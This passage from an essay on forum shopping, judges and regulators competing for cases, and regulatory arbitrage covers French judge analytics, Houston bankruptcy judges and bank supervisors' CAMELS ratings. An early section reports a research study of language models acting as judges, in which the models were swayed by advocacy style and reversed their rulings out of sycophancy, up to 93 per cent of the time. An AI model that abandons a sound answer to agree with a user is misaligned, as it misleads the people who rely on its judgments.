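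As with expert judges, another useful test is whether the framing helps good claims more than bad ones. A relevant argument that the judge would otherwise have missed should mostly help good claims. But a trick that works on the judge's feelings can help a bad claim at least as much, because its lawyer has little else to offer.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of style. They had a model argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin, so content explained part of the persuasion. They also asked two law graduates which arguments were more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, where the judge models consistently put it. The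 models were therefore responding to something that the graduates did not value. However, the graduates' rankings were an uncertain standard, since the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing.

### Judge analytics and the French ban

A lawyer can shape her case to a judge only if she knows something about that judge. Experienced local lawyers used to have most of this knowledge, and companies now sell it. Lex Machina, owned by LexisNexis, compiles statistics such as how often a judge grants a given kind of motion and how long cases take. These statistics help more with choosing a judge than with writing to one. Another LexisNexis product, Context, is more useful for writing because it identifies the decisions and passages a judge cites most.

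The value of this knowledge can be estimated with the same sort of model as before. Suppose that a lawyer can argue from a statute's text or from its purpose. Let D be the extra amount that the textual argument is worth before her judge, and suppose that D is normally distributed across judges with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If she guesses, she gains nothing on average. If she knows D, she always picks the better argument and gains half the average size of D. With imperfect knowledge, her expected gain is

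gain = rσ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4rσ

where r is the correlation between her estimate of D and its true value.

Suppose σ is $100,000 and each past ruling gives an estimate of D with a random error of $300,000. One ruling is worth about $13,000 to her, nine are worth $28,000, and 81 are worth $38,000. Perfect knowledge would be worth $40,000. With the same spread among judges, a free choice among five known judges was worth $116,000. On these invented numbers, framing recovers about a third of what a litigant loses when a lottery replaces a free choice among the five.

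Analytics also changes who knows the judge's record. An insurer with records of 81 rulings by the judge has an advantage of about $25,000 over the farmer if the farmer's lawyer knows of only one. The advantage disappears if both sides can buy the full record.

Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform act forbids anyone to reuse data identifying judges or court clerks for the purpose of "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices," according to a translation in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. Offenders face up to five years in prison and, according to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, a fine of up to €300,000. The law firm adds that France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban and noted the concern that profiles of judges could help people choose courts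 and judges.

The French ban followed a machine-learning comparison of the country's asylum judges, which found large differences between them. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) criticises the law for outlawing almost all analysis of individual judges, including ordinary legal scholarship. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* reports that French lawyers asked for similar protection for themselves.

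The ban makes it harder for litigants to predict a judge from public data, but repeat players can still draw on what they remember from their own cases. It may therefore reduce framing and shopping overall while increasing repeat players' advantage over newcomers.

A ban on comparing judges keeps them harder to predict. It may also preserve the differences that make them worth studying, because it removes pressure to reduce those differences. Publishing the asylum figures made the judges more predictable, but it also gave the public and the courts evidence of inconsistency that they could try to reduce.

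### The other side's brief

The main check on framing is the opposing lawyer, who is paid to attack it. In *Bostock*, the employers' lawyers answered the textual argument with one of their own, that nobody in 1964 would have understood the statute's words to cover sexual orientation. When both lawyers know their judge's preferred method, neither gains much from using it, and the judge can compare the best textual case on each side. Opponents also have a self-interested reason to point out misleading quotations and missing facts, and will do so.

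An opposing brief is less effective against a claim framed to win the judge's sympathy. If a farmer sues the manufacturer of a grain dryer over a barn fire, the manufacturer can't make itself as likeable as the farmer, and asking the judge to disregard the farmer's misfortune may only draw attention to it.

Suttle and Lillis also ran a test without an opponent, in which they asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it one argument for the opposite result. One version of Qwen3-32B changed its answer 93 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to reason more, did so only 11 per cent of the time. Claude's rate rose to 55 per cent when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of such models to agree with the user. They think hearing from two sides largely neutralises it, because there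 is no single user to agree with.

Courts often hear only one side. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other party. Brand owners in Schedule A cases commonly use these orders to freeze sellers' assets before the sellers know of the suit. Default judgments, which were common in the cases that Clermont and Eisenberg studied, are usually one-sided too.

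The court that approves national security surveillance in the United States ordinarily hears only from the government. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Some of the missing facts weakened the government's case. The model rules for American lawyers require a lawyer in a one-sided hearing to disclose all the important facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. But she has much less reason than an opponent would to look for facts that hurt her client.

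An opponent with a poor lawyer may be little better than no opponent. Even the judge model least affected by the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates decided for the strongest 63 per cent of the time, 13 points more than if the two had been evenly matched. If a human judge responded the same way to the lawyers in the burnt-barn case, the side with the better lawyer would gain $260,000 in the expected settlement, more than twice what the manufacturer lost through the tight schedule. A judge can make up some of the difference by checking the law independently, but has no easy way to discover evidence that a weak lawyer never collected.

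## Do courts change to attract the litigants who choose them?

Some judges change their habits to attract more cases, a practice that Klerman and Reilly call forum selling. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) point out that legal scholars often treat forum shopping as something only lawyers do, although judges have competed for cases in fields from bankruptcy to antitrust.

### Why a judge would want more work

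Most judges probably don't want more cases, but Klerman and Reilly's argument holds even if only a few do, because plaintiffs who can file almost anywhere will take a large share of cases to those few. A judge in a quiet district may want more interesting work, or the reputation that comes with it. Litigation also brings money to a small town, where visiting lawyers stay in hotels and hire local lawyers. Elected state judges may need campaign donations from the lawyers who file the suits.

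Some judges have said openly that they want to attract cases. In 2009 Pamela Pryor Dembe, who headed a Philadelphia trial court, told a reporter that mass injury suits could help the court's budget and that "we're taking business away from other courts." Juries there sometimes set the damages before deciding whether the defendant was liable. Critics thought this helped plaintiffs, because jurors had heard all about the injuries before they considered liability. In 2012 the court curbed both this practice and the grouping of related cases, and filings soon fell by 70 per cent.

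Judges who compete for cases tend to rely on powers that appeal courts seldom review closely, such as setting timetables and refusing summary judgment. These judges aren't necessarily dishonest. Klerman and Reilly acknowledge that local pressures may affect a judge's view of the right answer without the judge noticing.

How a court changes depends on who chooses it. When plaintiffs alone choose, a court attracts them by helping them. When two well-advised companies name a court in their contract, both want an accurate, inexpensive one, because such a court makes the deal worth more. New York has attracted contracts like these with a commercial division that has expert judges and efficient procedures.

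A contract doesn't help if only one side chooses the forum. Everyone who registers a domain name must accept arbitration of trademark disputes, but the trademark owner usually picks the firm that runs the arbitration, and the firm picks the arbitrator. Trademark owners won less often at eResolution, one of the first three firms, and it left the market in less than two years. Another firm issued eleven press releases in mid-2001, ten of them about victories for trademark owners. In a later statistical study, Kesan and Gallo attributed the firms' success to efficiency, so the early figures may overstate the bias.

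### Two courts and a hundred cases

Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, used a small game to show why courts might favour plaintiffs even if doing so reduces the total number of cases. Suppose two courts share 100 cases a year under an even-handed rule. If either court adopts a rule that favours plaintiffs, all plaintiffs prefer to file there, but the total falls to 60 because potential defendants take more care and more disputes settle. The table shows how many cases each court gets.

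| | B stays even-handed | B favours plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays even-handed | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| A favours plaintiffs | A 60, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

Court A does better by favouring plaintiffs whatever B does. It gets 60 cases instead of 50 if B stays even-handed, and 30 instead of none if B favours plaintiffs. B is in the same position, so each ends up with 30 cases when both could have kept 50.

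With n courts, the first to change gains if the new total of cases is more than 1/n of the old one, so the temptation to change grows with the number of courts. If two courts split 100 cases equally, neither would adopt a rule that cut litigation by 60 per cent in a single step, because the first to do so would hear all 40 remaining cases instead of its current 50. Klerman shows that they could still reach that rule by first adopting a milder one that cuts litigation by 40 per cent, because the first court to take each step would then gain cases.

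Judges also care about the law, which limits how far they will go to attract cases. Klerman includes this preference in a second version of the model. Suppose a judge earns £10 per case and would give up £2 per case to avoid a slightly pro-plaintiff rule, £4 to avoid a stronger one and £12 to avoid an outrageous one. If the total number of cases stays the same, competition pushes both courts to the stronger rule but no further, because the outrageous rule would leave a judge £2 worse off on every case. If she stops receiving the fee and has no other reason to want cases, she goes back to the rule she thinks best.

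### How to recognise a better court

Plaintiffs also like speed and expertise, so a growing caseload doesn't show whether a court has improved or begun to favour them. One test is whether defendants would choose the court too. Companies that expect a patent suit sometimes sue the patent owner first. Klerman and Reilly found 37 such suits from 2012 and 2013 in which every patent owner was based in East Texas, so the companies could certainly have sued there. They filed only two of the 37 in East Texas, while patent owners filed a quarter of the country's infringement suits there.

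Those figures are strong evidence that defendants disliked the court, but they don't show how much of that dislike was due to the judges and how much to the local juries, whom patent owners also liked.

The federal court in western Pennsylvania also tried to attract patent suits. It adopted special patent rules in 2005 and advertised its interest, but Klerman and Reilly found no sign that it tilted its procedures toward plaintiffs. Apart from one batch of transferred cases, it continued to receive 11 to 39 suits a year. They conclude that a court must offer plaintiffs something they want. However, the court was also slower to finish patent cases than any of the 25 most popular districts, so it wasn't offering faster service either.

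German courts also compete for cases. Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Klerman report in *Forum Selling Abroad* that these courts attract cases mainly through procedure that favours plaintiffs, including routine injunctions against the press without hearing the other side. These injunctions may be quick, but a publisher who had no chance to respond is unlikely to consider them better service.

Hylton (2015), in *Making Courts Attractive to Plaintiffs*, welcomed Klerman and Reilly's theory but noted that nobody had yet measured the net harm. To measure it, researchers need a court whose incentive to attract cases changes while other conditions stay much the same.

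### When English judges lost their fees

English judges once had a direct reason to want cases, because litigants paid them fees. By 1600 a plaintiff with almost any property, contract or injury claim could choose among three royal courts: King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer. In 1797 the chief justice of King's Bench earned £2,399 in fees on top of a £4,000 salary. Fees made up 13 to 19 per cent of the ordinary judges' incomes.

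The common-law courts allowed very few defences in contract cases. A borrower who repaid a loan but forgot to have the bond cancelled or get a written receipt might have to pay again. He could ask Chancery, a separate royal court, to order the creditor to stop pursuing the debt. Chancery also charged fees, and the people who sought these orders were defendants in the common-law courts. It developed defences such as mistake and the rule against penalty clauses. Each court's law thus helped the side that brought it business, as Klerman's theory predicts. He mentions another possible explanation, that common-law juries couldn't handle defences that Chancery's professional judges could.

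Parliament replaced the fees with fixed salaries in two steps, for most of the judges in 1799 and for the chief justices of King's Bench and Common Pleas in 1825. Both steps were part of a wider reform of official pay and weren't intended to change how judges decided cases. If fees had made judges favour plaintiffs, plaintiffs should have won less often afterwards.

Klerman checked this in the law reports and in the leading contract and injury cases that three modern textbooks cite:

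| Cases compared | Plaintiffs' wins before | Plaintiffs' wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Leading cases, 1600–1798 and 1800–1872 | 69% | 57% |
| Leading cases, 1775–1798 and 1800–1824 | 54% | 56% |
| All reported King's Bench cases, 1798 and 1800 | 56% | 40% |
| All reported Common Pleas cases, 1798 and 1800 | 54% | 60% |

The first row is Klerman's main evidence, and a fall that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the second row, which comes from a footnote, shows that the fall had already happened by the last quarter of the eighteenth century, when judges still received their fees. Klerman attributes the low figure for 1775–1798 largely to nine King's Bench cases from the early 1790s, all cited in a single textbook. Without those nine defeats, plaintiffs would have won about 66 per cent of that period's cases. However, removing defeats from only one period is bound to make that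 period look better for plaintiffs.

The 1825 statute had no visible effect. Klerman attributes this to each chief justice being only one of four judges who decided the reported cases together.

Statutes give him some further support. If the courts favoured plaintiffs, most of Parliament's corrections should have favoured defendants. Of the 28 relevant statutes that historians cite from before 1799, 41 per cent favoured plaintiffs, compared with 80 per cent of the ten that came later. Ten is a small sample, though, and only four remain if copyright laws are excluded.

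Adam Smith thought that competition between courts had made English justice faster and fairer. *Rivalry and superior dispatch* takes up his view and stresses that many English courts of the time depended on both competition and consent. Consent matters because two parties who agree on a court have no reason to want a biased one. But the plaintiff nearly always chose alone among the three royal courts, and Klerman knew of no contracts that named one of them to hear disputes.

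Faster trials could have helped honest litigants on both sides, but making a borrower pay the same debt twice helps only creditors. That rule was already old by 1600, so competition between courts may have preserved it rather than created it. The English record is consistent with forum selling, but the timing of the change is too uncertain to prove that fees caused courts to favor creditors.

### Who picks the bankruptcy court

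A large American company that can't pay its debts usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. It keeps operating while a judge supervises a plan to restructure its debts. It can file where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters, or where an affiliate already has a case. A subsidiary can therefore file first in the preferred court, and the parent can follow it there.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki uses the term "case placers" for the people who choose where a company files for bankruptcy, mainly executives, their lawyers and their bankers. A court that wants these cases has to please them. Klerman and Reilly note that it can approve higher legal fees, leave managers in their jobs, allow them bonuses and release them from personal liability. Bankruptcy judges also serve 14-year terms, and the committee that decides whether to reappoint them is likely to ask local bankruptcy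 lawyers about them.

LoPucki studied Delaware's bankruptcy court, which attracted no big cases in the 1980s but 87 per cent of them by the end of 1996. Of the large companies that reorganised there from 1991 to 1996, 54 per cent failed within five years, compared with 31 per cent in New York and 14 per cent in other courts. He blamed the failures there on fast proceedings and the judges' willingness to approve whatever the company and its allies proposed.

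Robert Rasmussen replied that LoPucki should have separated cases in which the company had agreed a plan with most creditors before filing. Among the remaining cases, he found no statistically significant difference between Delaware and other busy courts. Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel suggested that companies likely to do badly anyway prefer a cheaper, faster procedure, so Delaware may have attracted weak companies without making them weaker. They also found that earnings were as good at companies reorganised in Delaware as at those reorganised elsewhere.

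The results in courts that copied Delaware help to separate these explanations. If weak companies had only moved from one court to another, failures would have risen in one place and fallen elsewhere. LoPucki reports that refiling rates in the rest of the country rose to roughly Delaware's level, which fits his view that the practices themselves did harm. But the economy and the mix of bankrupt companies may also have changed, so a fair test would have to compare the outcomes of similar companies before and after each court changed its practices.

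Lenders who finance a company during bankruptcy often insist on a say in where it files, and they want managers to preserve the company's value. Suppliers and injured customers seldom have that influence. If a popular court were better, these creditors would recover at least as much there as similar creditors do elsewhere.

### Houston's two judges

Delaware's share of large public bankruptcies fell from 69 per cent in 2013 to 23 per cent in 2020, according to Daily Journal's *Who rules big-case bankruptcy*. Much of the business went to Houston, where the court had reserved complex cases for two judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur. LoPucki told the Southeast Texas Record, in *The battle for fees and cases*, that the court had probably selected judges who would appeal to the people deciding where to file. An adviser to struggling companies welcomed the arrangement, saying in *Commodity prices,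 judges' protocol draw major bankruptcy cases to Texas district* that, more importantly, it "cleared up which judge would not get such a case."

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, found in *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* that three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges heard 55 per cent of the large public company cases filed in 2020. According to the Daily Journal article, 20 large companies forum-shopped into the Houston court in 2020 and 2021, and a single law firm, Kirkland, brought 11 of those cases. In the two-court example, each plaintiff chooses separately. A firm that controls more than half of the incoming cases can put more pressure on a judge, because a judge who displeases it in one case may lose the next ten.

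Houston's defenders say that its judges did their jobs well. Chapter 11 filings of all sizes there rose from 361 in 2019 to 1,363 in 2020, and in Law360's *How COVID-19 Strengthened Texas as a Bankruptcy Hub* (2021), local lawyers credited the judges' accessibility, ingenuity and predictability. The pandemic also bankrupted many companies in 2020. A reader of Credit Slips' *Judge Shopping in Bankruptcy* (2021) argued that the biggest cases should go to competent specialists, but Levitin replied that he had no reason to think most bankruptcy judges couldn't handle them.

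"Predictability" can mean knowing how a court will apply the law, which benefits both creditors and companies. It can also mean knowing in advance which of several judges will hear the case, which mainly helps the company, since only the company can decide to file somewhere else.

Jones resigned in October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Booming Texas Bankruptcy Venue in Doubt After Judge Resigns* (2023) reported that he had kept secret a years-long relationship with a lawyer at Jackson Walker, a firm that regularly represented large companies in his court. He had helped create the two-judge panel. According to INSOL Europe, Houston received 16 of the country's 20 largest Chapter 11 cases in the first half of 2023. The University of Illinois reported that a group of legal scholars asked the court to abolish the panel. The court kept it, while other leading bankruptcy courts moved to random assignment.

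Large filings dipped after Jones's resignation and later recovered. Bloomberg Government's *Texas' Success in Luring Companies Now Extends to Bankruptcies* dates the end of the slump to July 2024, when Alfredo Pérez, a retired partner of a large law firm, took Jones's seat. Companies evidently hadn't come only for Jones. Levitin, quoted by Bloomberg Law, describes a guarantee of one of two willing judges as part of what the court is "selling", so he would say that companies came for the panel. But the recovery would look much the same if they valued Pérez's experience. If the court opened complex cases to all its judges and filings held up, that would be better evidence of quality.

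*Forum Selling as a Threat to the Rule of Law* (Iverson, 2026) proposes mandatory random assignment, with regional oversight of each court's local rules. As in suits over national policies, random assignment would do little where all of a court's judges follow the same practices. In the 1990s Delaware's bankruptcy court borrowed judges from other districts to cope with its caseload. According to LoPucki, if a visiting judge proposed sending a case to another court, the case quickly went to a different judge. One visiting judge told him this was because Delaware needed the money.

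### Delaware company law after the departures

Delaware also competes for the companies themselves. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Most of the country's largest public companies have chosen Delaware, and their fees supply a substantial part of the state's revenue. Klerman and Reilly see this as similar to forum selling, but with an important difference. Some scholars argue that managers gain from choosing a state whose law makes the company more valuable, so competition would lead to better law. Others think states compete by helping managers in ways that harm shareholders.

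In January 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Musk told companies not to incorporate in the state, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's incorporation to Texas. Early the next year the software company Dropbox moved its incorporation to Nevada, and newspapers reported that Meta was thinking of leaving Delaware too.

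Delaware's legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that a controlling shareholder who makes a deal with the company needs approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders to avoid close review by a judge. Under the new law, either approval is enough for most deals, but a controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders still needs both. The law also lets shareholders inspect fewer internal records before they sue.

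Shareholders challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, arguing that it took away powers the state constitution reserves for the Court of Chancery and unfairly wiped out claims over past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026. Here the legislature adapted to the people who choose the courts, and the judges then had to apply a milder rule. A few months earlier, the same court had restored Musk's pay package. Appeal courts often reverse trial judges, so that decision alone is weak evidence that the court was trying to keep companies in the state.

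Supporters of the amendments say the earlier rulings had made the law unpredictable and encouraged wasteful lawsuits. They may be right, but a controller's preference for the new law is poor evidence of it. Suppose he owns 20 per cent of the shares and most of the votes. The milder rule saves the company $5 million in legal costs but lets him take $50 million from it through a deal with another business he owns. The company loses $45 million overall. His share of that loss is $9 million, so he gains $41 million while the other shareholders lose $36 million. He would still want the rule if it saved nothing in legal costs.

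Companies kept leaving after the amendments. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in July 2025 that it was moving to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced in November that it was moving to Texas. Some companies were evidently not satisfied with the new law, but these moves don't show how many others stayed because of it. Many of the best-known public companies to leave had a founder or another shareholder in control, and controllers would gain most from weaker limits on what they can do. Shareholders have to approve such a move, but a controller with most of the votes can approve it alone.

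A founder is in a different position before the company first sells shares to the public, because buyers who expect him to take $50 million from it later will pay less for the shares, and he will bear much of that loss. Where new companies incorporate is therefore better evidence of the quality of a state's law than where controlled companies move later. If founders preparing to sell shares chose the state with the mildest rules and investors paid no less for the shares, that would support the view that competition had improved the law. If states with the mildest rules attracted mostly companies whose controllers had already sold shares to the public, capture would be the more likely explanation.

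## Do firms choose lenient regulators when the rules are the same?

A company that moves its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada gets different law as well as different judges, so its move can't show which of the two it wanted. American banking is a better test because many banks face the same rules under two supervisors, one of which is more lenient.

### Different rules and different enforcers

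*Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment." The parties restructure the deal to reduce regulatory costs but leave its economic substance largely unchanged. For example, a firm might lease a machine for its whole working life instead of borrowing to buy it, because regulators treat a lease more favourably than a debt.

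Firms sometimes exploit a difference between two rules. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms so that strict European privacy law would cover less of its user data. In other cases, two agencies apply the same rule but one is easier to satisfy. Only these cases test whether firms shift from gaming the rule to gaming the regulator, because a firm that moves to a weaker rule is still exploiting a rule.

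Research on international banking mostly concerns countries that differ in both their rules and their supervisors. In a 2012 article, the economists Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found that banks had moved money to countries with fewer regulations. The link was stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Because countries differ in their rules, their supervisors and much else, we can't tell from these flows how much each one mattered.

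Firms don't exploit every gap they see. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) lists the constraints Fleischer identified: legal, professional, ethical and political limits, and the cost of restructuring the deal.

### Why taking turns isolates the supervisor

An American commercial bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with a national charter. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

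Examiners visit each bank and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS, after the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 1 or 2 means few concerns, while a 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees. Ratings also affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

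A simple comparison of state and federal ratings would mislead, because banks choose their charters. If state ratings were better, state supervisors might be lenient, or safer banks might prefer state charters. A 1994 law made a better comparison possible. To reduce paperwork, it let state and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these rotations from 1996 to 2010 to compare the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank. Their main comparison amounts to

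rating = α + τ + δF + error

where α is the bank's own average, τ is whatever affected all banks in that quarter, and F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The calendar decides whose turn it is, so federal examiners have no reason to arrive more often when a bank is in trouble. The gap δ therefore measures the effect of the supervisor. Adding information about each bank's size, capital and profits hardly changed it, as one would expect if the rotation worked.

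The measured gap between supervisors can reflect the bank's behaviour as well as the examiner's judgement, since bankers know which supervisor will examine them next. Agarwal and colleagues found that reported bad loans, expenses and profits began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks were making themselves look better for the stricter examiner, the true difference between the supervisors is larger than the measured one.

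### How far the ratings differ

Federal examiners gave worse ratings, by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. The table shows how many of the rating changes at each group of banks came from federal examiners.

| Federal agency in the rotation | Share of downgrades | Share of upgrades |
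|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both groups together | 62% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues say that federal supervisors downgrade banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. If both carried out equal numbers of examinations, the combined figures give a ratio of about 1.6, and about 2.7 for the Federal Reserve alone. Most examinations left ratings unchanged. After a federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about seven for every 100 banks. State supervisors reversed much of this at the next examination, when upgrades exceeded downgrades by about five for every 100.

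Banks also reported more capital, more overdue loans and lower profits under federal supervision. Each extra quarter changed these figures by only 3 to 5 per cent of a standard deviation, but the periods were short. Lending grew at the same pace under both supervisors, so the stricter examinations don't seem to have reduced credit, at least immediately.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that state leniency delayed correction, though these differences alone don't show which supervisor was right. The gap between supervisors was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money by 2012, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past gap raised its likelihood of becoming a "problem bank" by 40 per cent.

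That last result is weaker than it looks, because a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, and the same agencies assign those ratings. A federal examiner who noticed trouble early would create a gap in the ratings before the bank got worse, even if nothing the state did could have changed the outcome. A regional property crash could also explain the results by state, since it could both cause bank failures and make state supervisors more lenient. In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* uses the more cautious "may adversely impact".

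Before the rotation began, federal supervisors took part in every round of examinations. Agarwal and colleagues also studied the effect of this change, comparing banks that began alternating with similar national banks and thrifts (savings institutions that specialise in home loans) over the eight quarters before and after it. The alternating banks' ratings improved, their expenses fell and they reported fewer bad loans. This fits the view that federal examiners had set the standard when both supervisors were involved.

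Alternation can delay correction. Suppose only federal examiners would notice a certain weakness, which can arise at any time. If they come every 12 months, the weakness lasts six months on average before they find it. When alternation stretches that interval to 24 months, the average rises to 12. At a small bank on the 18-month schedule, it rises from nine months to 18.

### Why state supervisors are more lenient

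Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations, which they call control, confusion and corruption.

The explanation with the most support was "control", meaning that state supervisors care more about the local economy and hesitate to act against a bank whose closure would put people out of work. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap by about 50 per cent, and an equivalent fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 per cent. State supervisors were therefore most lenient relative to federal ones when banks were most likely to need correction.

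"Confusion" means that state supervisors lack the money or skill to find problems. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

"Corruption" includes bribery, capture by the industry, and the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later employ them. Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency, and supervisors were stricter in states where more examiners left for jobs in finance.

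The evidence against a revolving door is inconclusive. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to count how many examiners moved into finance, and treated the same count as a sign of examiners' ability. If able examiners are stricter and also more likely to be hired, their strictness could hide some favouritism by examiners hoping for jobs. State supervisors were about 30 per cent more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. All three explanations could account for this, since a large bank employs more people, is harder to understand and pays higher fees to the state.

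The best remedy depends on the main reason supervisors are lenient. If they want to protect local jobs, a stricter ethics code would do little, because they may be entirely honest.

### Banks that switched supervisor

The rotation measures how supervisors differ when banks can't choose between them. Banks can, however, change supervisors by changing their charter. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that the ratings of banks that switched tended to improve whichever way they moved. In his simpler estimates, the chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12 to 5 per cent for a typical national bank that took a state charter, and from 13 to 4 per cent for a state bank that took a national one.

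Banks gained from switching between state and national charters in either direction. If lenient state supervisors were the only reason, banks moving to a national charter should have lost. Regulators may favour newcomers because most regulators depend on fees from the banks they supervise. Alternatively, each bank may move to whichever regulator judges it more favourably, or regulators may accept only the safest applicants.

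Rezende used differences in fees to deal with selection. New York's annual fee, for example, jumps when a bank's assets reach $50 million, which gives a bank near that size a reason to switch that has little to do with its safety. With this method, he estimated that a typical bank had almost no chance of a poor rating after a switch. The estimate barely changed when he used different fees, but he attributed its larger size mostly to the form of the statistical model. The evidence that ratings improve is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they improve.

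Later failures support the view that some of those ratings were too generous. Among banks with the same ratings, 0.74 per cent of those that had switched supervisor in the previous four years failed in a given year, compared with 0.27 per cent of the others. This suggests that a rating of 2 was a less reliable sign that a bank was sound if the bank had recently switched, though it doesn't mean that switching caused the failures.

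Colonial Bank switched regulators three times. It joined the Federal Reserve System as a state bank in 1997, took a national charter in 2003 and returned to a state charter in 2008, a year before it failed. The OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank at the time of the last switch and believed that its findings had prompted the move.

A new supervisor can also help a bank by being slow or badly informed. Silverton Bank had a rating of 2 when it moved to the OCC in August 2007. The OCC's examiners had already seen "significant weaknesses" but kept the rating. They did not complete a full examination until June 2008, when they gave the bank a 5.

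Rosen (2005) is more favourable to switching. He found that banks generally earned higher returns after changing regulators, with little sign of added risk, as one would expect if competition between regulators were useful. But the results varied over time, and Rezende notes that banks in Rosen's sample that switched after 1991 were more likely to fail. A lower fee or a regulator who understands the business can be a good reason to switch, and similar reasons can justify choosing a particular court.

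New banks also tended to set up in states with more lenient supervisors, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The banks may have been looking for leniency, or rapid growth in the number of banks may have left supervisors with less time for each one.

### A regulator that Congress abolished

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions and depended on their fees. In November 2006 the mortgage lender Countrywide announced that it would exchange its national bank charter for a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that the company expected better growth prospects as a savings institution, while some observers thought the OTS was more tolerant. According to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007), the converted bank would keep its premises and main lines of business.

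The official inquiry into the financial crisis concluded that Countrywide switched to a thrift charter because the OCC was examining its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve disliked a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest due. Both reasons concern enforcement, but the thrift charter also brought some different rules, so the case isn't purely one of choosing a more lenient regulator under the same rules.

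Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), became the largest bank failure in American history in September 2008. A congressional investigation blamed delayed action, caused largely by inconsistent oversight from the OTS and the FDIC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took over most of its work the next year. Many small banks then reportedly switched from federal to state charters. Some may have been looking for another lenient supervisor, though lower state fees would also explain the move.

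Regulators had already made switching less useful. The FFIEC (2009), a council of bank supervisors, said that conversions must not undermine supervisory action. According to the FDIC's summary of that policy, ratings and corrective programmes stay in place after a switch, and agencies should not consider applications while serious enforcement action is pending. Dodd-Frank made part of this law. A bank generally can't convert while it is under a formal enforcement order, or an agreement with its supervisor, over a significant matter (OCC, 2012).

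A bank that expects trouble can still try to leave before its supervisor issues an order. Keeping the old rating in place also helps a bank like Silverton, whose old rating was too good. The 2009 policy partly addresses this by covering proposed ratings of 3 or worse as well as current ones, but that works only if the old supervisor has noticed the problem.

### Ireland's role in European data protection

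The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets largely the same privacy rules for every member state and leaves enforcement to national regulators. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

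Most of these companies had Irish headquarters before the GDPR applied, and low corporate tax was one attraction, so their concentration there is poor evidence that they were shopping for a privacy regulator. Having an office in a country is also not enough to choose its regulator. In January 2019 France's regulator fined Google €50 million, rather than leaving the case to Ireland's, because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data.

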